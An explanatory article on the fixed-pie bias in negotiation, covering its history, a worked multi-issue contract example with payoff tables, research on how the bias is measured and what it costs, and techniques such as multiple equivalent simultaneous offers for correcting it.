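# Fixed-pie bias: wrongly assuming that interests are directly opposed

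## What the fixed-pie assumption is and when it is false

The fixed-pie assumption is the belief that the other side's interests in a negotiation are the exact reverse of one's own. People who hold it treat whatever is at stake as a pie of fixed size, so a larger slice for one party means a smaller one for the other. The belief is sometimes true, but when it is false, psychologists call it the fixed-pie bias, or in some papers the fixed-sum error, and it can leave both parties with less than they could have had.

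Floyd Spence, a member of the US Congress, made the fixed-pie assumption about the Cold War SALT arms talks. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) quotes his argument that the Soviet Union would accept only a treaty that served its own interests, and that if a treaty did that, "it can't be in our best interest". The first claim is sensible, but the second holds only if the two countries had no common interests, not even in spending less on weapons or avoiding an accidental war.

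*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) distinguishes two degrees of this mistake. In the first, negotiators assume that interests are directly opposed when they conflict only in part. In the second, negotiators fail to notice that they and the other party want exactly the same thing on some issue. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) measured both errors and found them unrelated.

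### From Follett to *Negotiating Rationally*

Mary Parker Follett, an American social reformer, wrote about this idea before it had a name. She lectured to business managers in the 1920s, after two decades in which employers and unions had fought over wages as a contest of strength. *Constructive Conflict* (Follett, 1925) describes three ways of dealing with a conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives something up. Follett thought compromises were unstable because people who give up part of what they want will try to get all of it later. In integration, the parties find a solution that makes room for both sides' desires, so neither has to sacrifice anything.

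Follett gives the example of a small room in the Harvard Library, where another reader wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They could have compromised by leaving it half open. Instead, they opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting, so the other reader got more air and Follett kept out of the north wind. Negotiation researchers now call this bridging, which means finding a new option that meets the needs underlying the parties' demands. Butler (1993), in *Alphatec*, adds that bridging depends on specific information, and that the parties will probably miss the solution if one of them withholds that information or does not listen.

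Follett acknowledged that integration has limits. Cohen's history of the concept, *A Labor Theory of Negotiation* (2020), quotes her example of two sons who both want the old family home. Cohen also argues that later scholars changed the meaning of "integration." Follett expected employers and workers to develop new wants by working together, with the goal of a common purpose for the whole enterprise. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie, in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), instead treated each party's preferences as settled before the talks began and asked whether some arrangement would leave both parties better off by those preferences. Research on the fixed-pie assumption follows Walton and McKersie in this, so it offers little insight into negotiations that change what people want.

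Walton and McKersie distinguished distributive bargaining, in which the parties divide a fixed total, from integrative bargaining, in which they can enlarge the total. They wrote that unions and managements often have a pure conflict of interest over wages, and they did not think goodwill could make every dispute integrative. But they also described a procedure of exchange in which each side gives priority to the item that it values most and that the other side would lose least by granting.

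The psychologists Dean Pruitt and S. A. Lewis used a numerical version of this kind of negotiation in 1975. As Butler describes the task, a buyer and a seller negotiate the prices of three items, and profit tables set how much each price is worth to each of them. Experimenters can therefore compare a pair's result with the best total the pair could have reached. Although the two parties negotiate only over prices, both can gain if each gives ground on one item and holds out on another.

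*Getting to Yes* (1981) introduced these ideas to the general public. In it, Roger Fisher and William Ury advised negotiators to look past stated positions to the interests behind them. The book's acknowledgements mention Follett, as Wolters Kluwer's *To Mary Parker Follett* points out.

In *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*, Tsay and Bazerman (2009) trace the study of this bias to Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). Raiffa asked how to advise a real negotiator who faces a fallible opponent, rather than the perfectly rational players of game theory. Such advice requires a list of the errors people make. Bazerman and Neale (1983), in *Heuristics in Negotiation*, listed five, including overconfidence, neglect of the other party's perspective, and the tendency to enter a negotiation assuming a "fixed pie". According to them, this assumption keeps negotiators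 from developing the options that would serve both sides best.

Their book *Negotiating Rationally* (1992) belongs to the same line of work. According to Tsay and Bazerman, these researchers considered negotiators rational if they pursued their objectives as well as possible, whatever those objectives were. Two parties who accept one deal when another would have been better for both therefore fail by their own standards.

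### A worked example

Suppose a buyer and a seller have four matters to settle in a contract. Points measure how much each outcome is worth to each side, with the buyer's points before the slash and the seller's after.

| Issue | Options (buyer / seller) | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | fast: 40 / 0 | middle: 20 / 8 | slow: 0 / 16 |
| Payment | late: 16 / 0 | middle: 8 / 20 | early: 0 / 40 |
| Price | low: 20 / 0 | middle: 10 / 10 | high: 0 / 20 |
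| Start date | early: 12 / 12 | middle: 6 / 6 | late: 0 / 0 |

Price is a distributive issue, so one side's gain equals the other's loss. The start date is a compatible issue because both sides prefer the same outcome. Delivery and payment are integrative issues because the two sides weigh them differently, so both can gain by trading one for the other. The buyer has 40 points at stake on delivery and only 16 on payment, while the reverse is true for the seller.

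Researchers build negotiation exercises from distributive, compatible and integrative issues. In *Group Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Predicts Intergroup Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2018), teams of Chinese executives negotiated an engineering contract. Responsibility was the distributive issue and the emission level was the compatible one. The two integrative issues were technology transfer, worth up to 3,200 points to the buyer and 1,200 to the seller, and price, worth up to 1,200 to the buyer and 3,200 to the seller.

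In the example, negotiators who split every difference choose the middle option on all four issues and get 44 points each. They could have agreed on fast delivery, early payment, a middle price and an early start instead.

| Issue | Middle on everything | Better package | Change for buyer | Change for seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20 / 8 | 40 / 0 | +20 | −8 |
| Payment | 8 / 20 | 0 / 40 | −8 | +20 |
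| Price | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Start date | 6 / 6 | 12 / 12 | +6 | +6 |
| Total | 44 / 44 | 62 / 62 | +18 | +18 |

Of the 18 extra points for each side, 12 come from logrolling, which means conceding on an issue that matters less to you in return for a gain on one that matters more. The buyer gives up 8 points on payment and gains 20 on delivery, and the seller gives up 8 on delivery and gains 20 on payment. The other 6 come from the start date, where neither side had to concede anything. The joint gain, the total value of the agreement to both sides, rises from 88 points to 124, the highest possible in this table.

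A buyer who holds the fixed-pie assumption would not propose the better package. The buyer knows one column of the table and fills in the seller's by reversing it: 40 points for slow delivery, 16 for early payment, 20 for a high price and 12 for a late start. In that imagined table, every possible package is worth a total of 88 points to the two sides. The 44–44 compromise then looks like an even split of everything available, while the package that is really worth 62 to each side looks like 62 for the buyer and 26 for the seller, an offer the buyer would expect to offend the seller.

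### A test for opposed interests

In game theory, two parties' interests are fully opposed only if, for every pair of possible settlements, whichever one side prefers, the other likes less. A single pair in which both sides prefer the same settlement, as they do with the 62–62 package over the 44–44 one, is enough to refute the assumption. Confirming it takes much more work because every pair has to be checked, and four issues with three options each make 81 packages and 3,240 pairs.

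Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, put the condition into symbols. Let u₁(s) and u₂(s) be the values that the two sides place on a settlement s. Their interests are fully opposed when, for all settlements s and t,

u₁(s) ≥ u₁(t) exactly when u₂(s) ≤ u₂(t).

If each side values a gamble at the average of its possible results, this condition is equivalent to u₂ = −a·u₁ + b, where a is positive. One can then rescale one side's points so that the two sides' points always sum to zero, which is what "zero-sum" means. Game theorists had relied on this equivalence since the 1950s, and the economist Robert Aumann stated it explicitly in 1987, but the first full proof, for a limited class of games, came only in 2009.

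By the equation, each of the three issues in the example is a case of full opposition when taken alone. The seller's points equal 16 minus 0.4 times the buyer's on delivery, 40 minus 2.5 times the buyer's on payment, and 20 minus the buyer's on price. But the parties' interests are no longer fully opposed when they negotiate delivery and payment together, because the rates differ. Each point the buyer gains takes 0.4 points from the seller on delivery and 2.5 on payment, so both can gain if the buyer collects points on delivery and gives some back on payment. If the rate were the same on every issue, no trade could help both sides, however many issues there were.

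So nobody can tell from the topic alone whether an issue is distributive. Indisputably's *Moving Negotiation Theory from the Tower of Babel* reports negotiation scholar James Sebenius's complaint about the standard labels, which is that dividing money is not inherently distributive or integrative. Price is distributive in the table above and integrative in the exercise that Yang and colleagues used.

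Interests are directly opposed only if the two sides rank gambles, as well as certain outcomes, in reverse order. Khan and colleagues warn that opposition over certain outcomes does not always extend to gambles. Suppose a single issue has three possible outcomes, worth 10 / 0, 6 / 6 and 0 / 10 to the two sides. They rank these outcomes in reverse order, yet both prefer the sure 6 to a coin toss between the extremes, which is worth 5 to each.

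The points must also include everything a party cares about. Tsay and Bazerman cite an experiment in which people preferred seven dollars each to eight dollars for themselves and ten for the other person. They cared about relative gains, meaning what they got compared with the other person. A buyer who cared only about being ahead of the seller would find 62–62 no better than 44–44. If both sides felt that way, their interests would be fully opposed and the fixed-pie assumption would be correct.

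### Dividing the pie, and the case of a single price

The parties must still divide a larger pie. Once the buyer and seller have traded delivery for payment and agreed on an early start, the price determines how they split 124 points. A low price gives the buyer 72 and the seller 52, and a high price does the reverse. Both sides do better under either result than under the 44–44 compromise, but their interests in the price are directly opposed because it doesn't change the total. A larger total also doesn't guarantee that both sides gain. Fast delivery, a middle payment date, a low price and an early start add up to 112 points, compared with 88 for the compromise, but the buyer gets 80 of them and the seller gets 32, which is 12 fewer than under the compromise. Cohen notes that most negotiation scholars since the 1980s have recommended using some norm of fairness to divide the total and left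 the parties to decide which.

When price is the only issue, the fixed-pie assumption is correct. Bazerman's example is haggling over a piece of jewelry in a bazaar, where every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller does not receive. Bazerman says such cases make up a small percentage of negotiations, but gives no count to support this. Contracts between organisations usually involve delivery, service, financing and timing as well as price. Even a simple sale may also involve quantity, and both parties can gain from a larger order at a slightly lower price per unit.

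Even when price is the only issue, the buyer's and seller's interests are opposed only over which price to choose. If the seller would accept anything above $100 and the buyer would pay anything up to $150, both prefer a sale at $120 to no sale. Spence overlooked this comparison between a deal and no deal in his argument about the arms treaty. If American and Soviet interests had been opposed across all outcomes, including the absence of a treaty, the two governments could not both have preferred the same treaty to none.

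Delay can hurt both sides of a negotiation. Thompson and Loewenstein had 42 business students, in 21 pairs, play a union and a management whose only dispute was the hourly wage. Each extra dollar was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million. If a pair had not settled after two rounds of offers, a strike began. A ten-day strike cost the union $1 million and management $2.5 million, so both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same wage on the first day. Strikes still lasted 7.4 days on average. Thompson and Loewenstein attribute this to self-serving ideas of a fair wage, not to the fixed-pie assumption, which was true of the wage.

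## How to detect the assumption and what it costs

Negotiators can reach a poor agreement because they misread each other's interests, or because they are tired or stubborn. To find out how often the fixed-pie assumption is the cause, psychologists have to measure what negotiators believe as well as what they agree to.

### Guessing the other side's payoffs

The most direct method is to ask negotiators to fill in the other side's payoff table, then compare their guesses with the true numbers. Thompson and Hastie used it in their 1990 studies. *To Err Is Human* (Drake, 1995) describes a study in which 180 people played the buyer or the seller of a car and negotiated its financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate. Each issue had five possible outcomes. Financing and delivery were worth more to one side, while colour and tax were worth more to the other. The participants guessed their opponent's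 payoffs before they started, after five minutes, and at the end.

Sellers could earn from $0 to $4,000 on financing. They showed the fixed-pie bias if they guessed that the buyer's earnings fell from $4,000 to $0 in the same steps as their own rose. Those who guessed a different range had at least considered that financing might matter more or less to the buyer.

The incompatibility error, failing to see that the other side wants the same outcome, needs a separate score. In the contract example from the previous section, the seller has 16 points at stake on delivery and 40 on payment, and both sides want an early start. A buyer could see that both want an early start but misjudge how much delivery and payment matter to the seller, or the reverse.

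| Buyer's guess: delivery | Buyer's guess: payment | Buyer's guess: start date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points at stake | 40 points at stake | seller wants early | none |
| 40 | 16 | seller wants early | fixed-pie bias |
| 16 | 40 | seller wants late | incompatibility error |
| 40 | 16 | seller wants late | both |

Thompson and Hastie found that most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Drake puts the share at "nearly all." Many then discovered that joint gains were possible, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned this early earned more than those who learned it late. According to Drake, negotiators who assumed a fixed pie also made more demands and used more pressure tactics. A substantial number never noticed that they and their opponent wanted the same thing.

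When experimenters ask negotiators what the other side earned from the finished deal, most guess about as much as they earned themselves, and the accuracy of these guesses has little to do with how well they did in the negotiation. Such guesses are compatible with the fixed-pie assumption, though they look like evidence against it. A buyer who assumes that the seller's payoffs are the reverse of her own, and who splits the difference on every issue, will also conclude that both sides earned 44 points. To find out whether negotiators hold the assumption, experimenters have to ask about deals that the pair did not make.

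### Listening to what negotiators say

One weakness of a payoff form is that negotiators who have no idea what the other side wants must still fill it in, and the easiest way is to reverse their own numbers. A companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990), therefore compared the numerical guesses with rating-scale answers and with comments that negotiators made while thinking aloud. All three measures showed the fixed-pie assumption at the start. The comments also showed six differences in how biased and accurate negotiators saw the situation after five minutes of talks.

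In the companion paper, people's bias five minutes into the negotiation predicted how well they did, but the bias they arrived with did not. Negotiators who arrive with the assumption have not yet lost anything by it, so the time to check for it is shortly after talks begin. A colleague who takes notes can do this without a payoff table, by writing down what each team member thinks the other side cares about most and what evidence they have for it.

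### Changing the name on a proposal

A third method keeps a proposal the same and changes its supposed author. In 1990 the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross asked Americans to judge a plan to cut both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. Some heard that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed it, and others heard that President Reagan had. Bazerman reports that 56% of those told it was Gorbachev's plan thought it favoured the Soviet Union, compared with 27% of those told it was Reagan's.

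The first figure agrees with Ross's own account, but the second does not. In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, Ross (1995) reports that 44% of people thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States when it was attributed to Gorbachev, compared with 80% when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts and 90% when it was attributed to Reagan. So 56% thought it favoured the Soviet Union under Gorbachev's name and 10% under Reagan's, a gap of 46 percentage points, not 29. Most of that gap came from distrust of Gorbachev, since people judged the analysts' plan almost as favourably as Reagan's.

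Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, which means valuing a proposal less because an opponent made it. The effect also occurs outside the Cold War. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Maoz, Ward and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a peace plan written by Israelis. They liked it less when they believed it came from the Palestinians. In a second study, hawkish Israeli Jews thought a proposal from their dovish government was relatively bad for their people and good for the other side, while doves did not.

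Bazerman treats reactive devaluation as a result of the fixed-pie assumption, and Spence's argument about the SALT treaty shows how the assumption could lead to it. But people can devalue an offer for other reasons. They may reason that a government knows which of its own missiles are obsolete and will offer those first, or they may read vague terms more suspiciously when an enemy wrote them. Maoz and colleagues studied this last possibility in a third experiment. Reactive devaluation can also occur when the pie really is fixed, as when a buyer hears a seller's price and immediately thinks it is too high.

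The question in the arms-control study measured more than the fixed-pie assumption, because a person who answered that the plan favoured the Soviet Union might still have thought that both countries would gain from it, only unequally. The fixed-pie assumption is a belief about what the other side wants, while reactive devaluation is a judgment about what an offer is worth. Evidence of reactive devaluation therefore supports the fixed-pie assumption only when people condemn an offer because it helps the opponent.

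### What the bias costs

*Integrative bargaining in a competitive market* (Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale, 1983 working paper, published in a journal in 1985) describes an experimental market in which buyers and sellers could make a series of deals with different partners. Each deal covered delivery, a discount and financing. Pairs who chose the middle option on all three issues earned $4,000 each, while pairs who traded delivery for financing earned $5,200 each. Compromising therefore cost each side $1,200, almost a quarter of what they could have earned. Deals moved towards the better trade as traders gained experience in the market. The early compromises are consistent with the fixed-pie assumption, but the experiment didn't record traders' beliefs, so it can't prove that the assumption caused them.

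The waste is easier to see on compatible issues, where both sides want the same outcome. Bazerman describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson with eight issues, two of them compatible. In 39% of pairs, the negotiators failed to agree on the shared outcome for at least one of the two. Bazerman doesn't say which of Thompson's experiments produced the figure. If missing one issue didn't change a pair's chance of missing the other, the failure rate was about 22% for each issue. Even the negotiators who got the shared outcome often believed they had beaten the other side on it, and Bazerman warns that this mistake makes people overrate how persuasive they are.

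A lose-lose agreement is one that both sides like less than another available settlement. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found such agreements throughout. According to Thompson's textbook, *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, negotiators failed to recognise compatible interests about half the time and reached lose-lose agreements about a fifth of the time. Many pairs who misjudged each other must therefore have reached the right outcome anyway. This can happen when one side proposes what it wants and the other, wanting the same thing, accepts at once.

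Thompson and Hrebec note that people sometimes settle for the worse outcome even when they know that their interests are compatible. For example, a negotiator might hide a shared preference, planning to "concede" it later in exchange for something else, and then run out of time. Correcting the fixed-pie assumption would not help in such a case.

### Whether the belief causes the loss

Accurate negotiators earn more, but their accuracy may not be the cause. Thompson and Hastie measured negotiators' beliefs at each stage and did not assign them at random. A talkative opponent, for instance, might both reveal what matters to them and agree more readily to a trade, so the pair would learn more and earn more even if the learning contributed little. Stronger evidence has to come from experiments that change negotiators' beliefs and then compare the resulting deals.

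In the companion paper, people's expectations before the talks did not predict their results. Their results depended on whether they corrected the expectation of a fixed pie once they had someone to talk to. This makes it less likely that people who expect a fixed pie are simply worse negotiators, because their expectations before the talks should then have predicted their results.

Researchers also disagree about how the belief leads to a bad deal, as Pinkley, Griffith and Northcraft (1995) note in *"Fixed Pie" a la Mode*. Their title refers to two possible explanations, the availability of information and the way people process it. Negotiators who are sure that interests conflict may never ask about the other side's priorities, or they may hear the answer and misread it, taking "delivery isn't a big concern for us" as a bluff. Asking more questions would solve the first problem but not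 the second.

### Why people assume a fixed pie

In *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, Bottom and Paese (1997) trace the assumption to false consensus, the tendency to use oneself as a guide to other people and so overestimate how many share one's views. A buyer who cares most about delivery assumes that the seller does too. Because they want opposite things on delivery, the buyer expects a hard fight over it and sees nothing to trade. This mistake involves no hostility or greed. The explanation implies that people should judge the other side's priorities better when they have other information to go on, such as what sellers usually care about.

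Projection explains the fixed-pie bias well, but it does not easily explain the incompatibility error. A buyer who wanted an early start and projected that wish onto the seller would conclude, correctly, that the seller wanted an early start too. People who miss a shared preference seem instead to assume that an opponent must want the opposite of what they want. Separate causes for the two errors would fit Thompson and Hastie's finding that the errors are unrelated. They would also fit Thompson's finding in *The influence of experience on negotiation performance* that practice made people better at logrolling, but their ability to recognise similar interests remained markedly limited.

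Other explanations focus on motives. Drake describes a suggestion by Neale and Bazerman that the setting puts some negotiators in a competitive frame of mind, which distorts their judgment. If so, people from cultures that value competition less should make the mistake less often. Drake tested this in negotiations between people of different nationalities and found that cultural orientation affected judgment errors, but no more than other features of the situation did. Gelfand and Christakopoulou (1999), in *Culture and Negotiator Cognition*, compared American and Greek students and found that the Americans made more fixed-pie errors than the Greeks after negotiating.

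Taking sides also appears to matter. In *They saw a negotiation*, a 1995 paper by Thompson, people who watched a negotiation without a stake in it were more likely to notice compatible interests than the negotiators themselves. In a second experiment, greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate and partisan observers less so. Lack of effort alone does not explain this result, because involvement should then have helped both groups. Projecting one's own priorities does not easily explain why involvement made partisans less accurate, either. Projection probably better explains how people misjudge priorities, while partisanship helps explain why they overlook compatible interests.

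### Three parties, or a single price

Nearly all of these experiments involved two people, and the assumption seems to weaken when a third joins. *The "Fixed" Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic Versus Multiparty Negotiations* (Kern, Brett and colleagues, 2020) found that negotiators held it less strongly in three-party talks than in two-party ones. It should also be harder to maintain logically. If A's interests are the exact reverse of both B's and C's, then B and C must want the same things, so the three cannot all be directly opposed. Anyone who thinks this through will start to look for partial agreement.

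When two parties bargain over one price, the fixed-pie assumption is true, but negotiators make a different mistake. Larrick and Wu (2007), in *Claiming a Large Slice of a Small Pie*, found that negotiators consistently underestimated the bargaining range, the distance between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept, and so overestimated how much of it they had won.

Larrick and Wu explain this by the feedback that negotiators receive. If a seller would accept anything above $100, a buyer who believes the limit is $80 offers $85, is refused, and learns that the estimate was wrong. A buyer who believes the limit is $120 offers $125, gets a deal, and overpays while thinking that the seller had almost nothing left to give. So only buyers who are too optimistic about the seller's limit discover their mistake. A buyer who splits the difference on every issue could also miss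 a mistake, because an opponent who accepts the compromise gives no sign that a better package existed.

### What the experiments cannot measure

These exercises contain joint gains by design, so a participant who always assumes that interests are opposed will be wrong every time. The same person would be right every time when haggling over a necklace. The experiments measure how common the assumption is, but not how often it is false outside the laboratory, which depends on how many real disputes contain something to trade. To find out whether people can tell the two situations apart, an experimenter would have to give them both kinds and count how often they mistake each for the other.

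Drake cites earlier research suggesting that opponents rarely attach identical importance to every issue. That is enough for some trade to exist, but it may be a small one. Suppose each side values its favourite of two issues r times as much as the other issue, and the two have opposite favourites. Compared with splitting both issues down the middle, trading them raises each side's payoff by the fraction

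(r − 1) / (r + 1).

In the contract example, r is 40/16, or 2.5, so the trade on delivery and payment is worth 43% more than the compromise. If r were 1.1, the trade would be worth about 5% more, and a busy negotiator might reasonably not look for it. So the size of the loss in an experiment depends on numbers the experimenter chose.

Experimenters also tell participants what to want, whereas Drake mentions real negotiators who want to finish quickly and divorcing spouses who use the talks to hurt each other. When such people settle for less money than they could have had, an outsider may mistake their preference for an error.

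### Zero-sum beliefs outside bargaining

Some people believe more generally that one party's success requires another's failure. Surveys can measure the strength of this zero-sum belief but usually not its accuracy, because there is no payoff table for society to check it against. The fixed-pie bias, by contrast, is a mistake about one opponent's interests. A person can have either without the other. For example, someone who thinks that most people can prosper together may still wrongly assume that a seller's interests are directly opposed to their own.

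*Zero-Sum Bias* (Meegan, 2010) tested for the assumption in a setting where it was known to be false. The participants were students at a university that graded work against a fixed standard, so one student's high mark did not leave fewer for others. Meegan showed them the marks that most of a class had already received for a presentation and asked them to predict the next one. When many marks had been high, more participants predicted a low mark. When many had been low, they did not predict more high marks. Participants therefore seemed to treat high marks as scarce, rather than simply expecting results to even out.

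People make a similar mistake about ordinary trade. *Win-Win Denial* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2022) asked participants whether each party to a simple voluntary exchange ended up better or worse off. Participants often denied that both had gained, and they thought buyers less likely to benefit than sellers. Johnson and colleagues attribute this mainly to people confusing wealth with money, so that whoever ends up with the cash looks like the winner, and forgetting that buyers have reasons for buying. People in negotiations also neglect the other side's reasons, but the participants here had no stake in the deal.

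In *Belief in a Zero-Sum Game as a Social Axiom*, Różycka-Tran, Boski and Wojciszke (2015) surveyed more than 6,000 people in 37 countries about the general form of this belief, which they describe as a lasting conviction that social relations are antagonistic because goods are finite. The belief tended to be stronger in poorer countries. Where an economy barely grows, one family's gain may well come at a neighbour's expense, so this pattern does not show that people in poorer countries reason worse.

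For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn, Sequeira and Stantcheva surveyed 20,400 US residents about their views and their family history over four generations, and found signs that experience shapes zero-sum thinking. People with immigrant backgrounds or whose families had risen economically were less inclined to it, while people whose ancestors had been enslaved were more inclined to it. Slavery enriched one group at the direct expense of another, so for these families the belief may reflect an accurate memory. The belief also cuts across party lines, since people who held it more strongly favoured both more redistribution of income and tighter limits on immigration.

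## How to correct the assumption in a negotiation

The aim of preparation is to turn the fixed-pie assumption into a set of guesses that the first few minutes of conversation can test.

### Before the talks

Negotiators can start by working out their own priorities, which they do not always recognise, as Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*. Scoring every option on every issue, as in the contract table, makes them decide how much faster delivery is worth compared with a lower price.

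Next, guess the other side's scores on a separate sheet and write down a reason for each guess. If the only reason is that the issue matters to you, mark the guess as unknown. The buyer in the contract example might write this:

| Issue | Buyer's points at stake | Guess about the seller | Reason | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 40 | unknown | none | ask what fast delivery would involve |
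| Payment | 16 | matters a lot | seller asked twice about deposits | offer early payment in return for something |
| Price | 20 | wants it high | sellers usually do | compare it with other issues |
| Start date | 12 | unknown | none | ask for the seller's preferred date first |

The evidence for this step is indirect. It comes from the studies of how beliefs change during negotiations, which don't show that a worksheet is the best way to change them. Negotiators can also become convinced of a guess once they have written it down, so the last column matters more than the third.

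### Training people to see trades

When Bazerman asks executives why they missed a trade in a simulated negotiation, they say they didn't know one was possible. Business schools use case studies to teach students to find such trades, but students often don't apply the lesson outside the classroom. Someone who reads about a clever shipping contract may remember the details about shipping but miss the same opportunity in a salary negotiation.

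*Analogical encoding facilitates knowledge transfer in negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999) tested a remedy in which trainees compared two cases that used the same strategy. In the first experiment, undergraduates who made this comparison were more likely to propose the best strategies and less likely to propose compromises. In the second, management students who had compared two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiation as students who had read the same cases separately.

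The same three researchers then tried the method on teams. Some teams compared two cases and identified the principle behind them, while others analysed each case on its own. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, by Loewenstein and colleagues, reports that the teams that made the comparison used the strategy more often in a new face-to-face negotiation. Teams that analysed the cases separately did no better than teams with no training. Both groups had read the same material, so the comparison itself must have made the difference. *Learning and transfer*, by Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, reports a third set of experiments, in which trainees used the strategy more often when they had more help making the comparison.

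These experiments measured what people did, so they don't show whether the trainees stopped assuming a fixed pie or learned to look for a trade anyway. That difference may not matter to a trainer, but how long the habit lasts matters more, and success in a classroom exercise is weak evidence that trainees will still look for trades in a contract negotiation a year later.

Another way to train people is to tell them what their opponents wanted. Thompson and DeHarpport (1994), in *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation*, had pairs complete four bargaining tasks. After each task, some people received a full account of their opponent's interests, some learned only how well the opponent had done, and some were told nothing. Those who got the full account judged later opponents more accurately and reached better joint agreements. Learning only the opponent's result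 did not help, perhaps because the fixed-pie assumption also predicts results such as 44–44.

Full feedback does not always improve trading. An earlier experiment, reported in *A method for examining learning in negotiation* (Thompson, 1992), found that it had no effect on logrolling, which improved with practice anyway. People got worse with practice at recognising compatible issues, but feedback limited the decline. Together, the two results suggest that feedback may be most useful for correcting mistakes that people don't learn to avoid through experience, such as overlooking compatible issues.

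*Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared four kinds of training with practice alone. People who compared cases or watched skilled negotiators reached better deals than those who only practiced. Lectures and information about the other side's interests gave results in between, not reliably different from any other group's, so the experiment doesn't show whether they help. The people who had watched others improved most but were the worst at explaining what they had learned, so a company that tests its trainees with written questions could underrate this method.

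### Asking about priorities and revealing your own

Once talks begin, the easiest way to check the assumption is to ask the other side questions. Bazerman thinks many executives ask too few because they see negotiation as a chance to persuade, and they plan their next remark while the other side is speaking. He suggests that a company hiring a technology consultant ask what the consultant's firm does to make sure it meets deadlines. The answer may show whether a tight deadline would be easy or expensive for the firm to meet.

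The other side may not answer unless it gets something in return. Bazerman advises revealing a little first, because negotiators often reciprocate, and choosing information that suggests a possible trade. The company might say that punctual delivery is critical because its last contractor missed deadlines, and then ask what the consultant cares about most. It does not have to reveal how much it could afford to pay. If the consultant later asks for one more concession, the company can agree in exchange for a concession on an issue it values more.

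A negotiator who reveals priorities may be exploited, but one who hides them may miss a trade or get no deal at all. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School calls this *The Negotiator's Dilemma*. Suppose the buyer in the contract example admits that delivery matters most. The seller, who can easily deliver quickly, might pretend that fast delivery is a great sacrifice and demand early payment and a high price in return. With an early start, that package is worth 52 points to the buyer and 72 to the seller. The buyer still does better than under the 44–44 compromise, but the seller takes most of the gain. A tougher seller might offer only middle delivery for the same concessions, which would leave the buyer with 32.

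Trust is the usual answer to this dilemma. In *Interpersonal Trust Within Negotiations*, Kong, Dirks and Ferrin (2014) combined 38 studies and found considerable support for their model, in which people who trust each other cooperate more and compete less, and so reach better joint results. But trust can be misplaced, and negotiators often meet as strangers, so they need a way to learn each other's priorities that doesn't depend on honesty.

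### Offering several packages at once

A negotiator can offer the other side a choice of packages instead of asking which issue matters more to them. Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers, or MESOs, are two or more complete packages that are worth the same to the person offering them. The negotiator builds them from the scores assigned during preparation. *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation, gives the example of someone who much prefers London to New York and so scores them 100 and 50. Adding up the scores across the issues shows which packages are equally good. The usual recommendation is to offer three, but two are enough to show how the method works.

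Suppose the buyer in the contract example offers these:

| Issue | Package A (buyer / seller) | Package B (buyer / seller) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | fast: 40 / 0 | middle: 20 / 8 |
| Payment | middle: 8 / 20 | middle: 8 / 20 |
| Price | high: 0 / 20 | low: 20 / 0 |
| Start date | early: 12 / 12 | early: 12 / 12 |
| Total | 60 / 52 | 60 / 40 |

The buyer can see only the first number in each pair. If the seller's interests were the exact reverse of the buyer's, two packages worth the same to the buyer would also be worth the same to the seller. So if the seller clearly prefers one of them, the fixed-pie assumption is wrong.

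Here the seller prefers A. Because the packages differ only in delivery and price, the buyer learns that the seller would rather speed up delivery than accept a low price. The choice gives no information about payment, which is the same in both packages. But the buyer's worksheet suggests that payment matters to the seller, so the buyer can propose changing A to early payment and a middle price. The resulting package, the best in the table, gives the buyer 62 points instead of 60 and the seller 62 instead of 52.

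A choice between real offers is also harder to dismiss as a bluff than a statement about priorities. A seller who picked B to hide an interest in price would risk being held to a package worth 12 points less. The method works less well if the packages differ on every issue, because the buyer can't tell which difference led to the seller's choice. It fails if the buyer scored the packages carelessly and they aren't really equal.

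*Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which negotiators opened with either a single package or a choice of packages. Those who offered a choice got better results for themselves because recipients thought they were making a more sincere attempt to reach agreement. They also gained a reputation for being cooperative.

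Joint results improved too. Bazerman recommends making several offers because negotiators can learn from the other side's reactions, but Leonardelli and colleagues found a different reason for the improvement, which was that several packages were more likely to include one that suited the recipient as a starting point. In the contract example, a buyer who picked A or B at random would offer the seller 46 points on average, while a seller who can choose gets 52. The benefit to the pair is less certain than the benefit to the person making the offers, since Yao and colleagues describe the effects on joint gains as largely mixed across the six experiments.

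### Packages when trust is low

Negotiators who won't discuss their priorities can still reveal them through their offers. If a seller keeps giving way on delivery but never on payment, the buyer can work out that payment matters more to the seller. This only works if the offers cover several issues, because offers about price alone show only that the seller wants a higher price.

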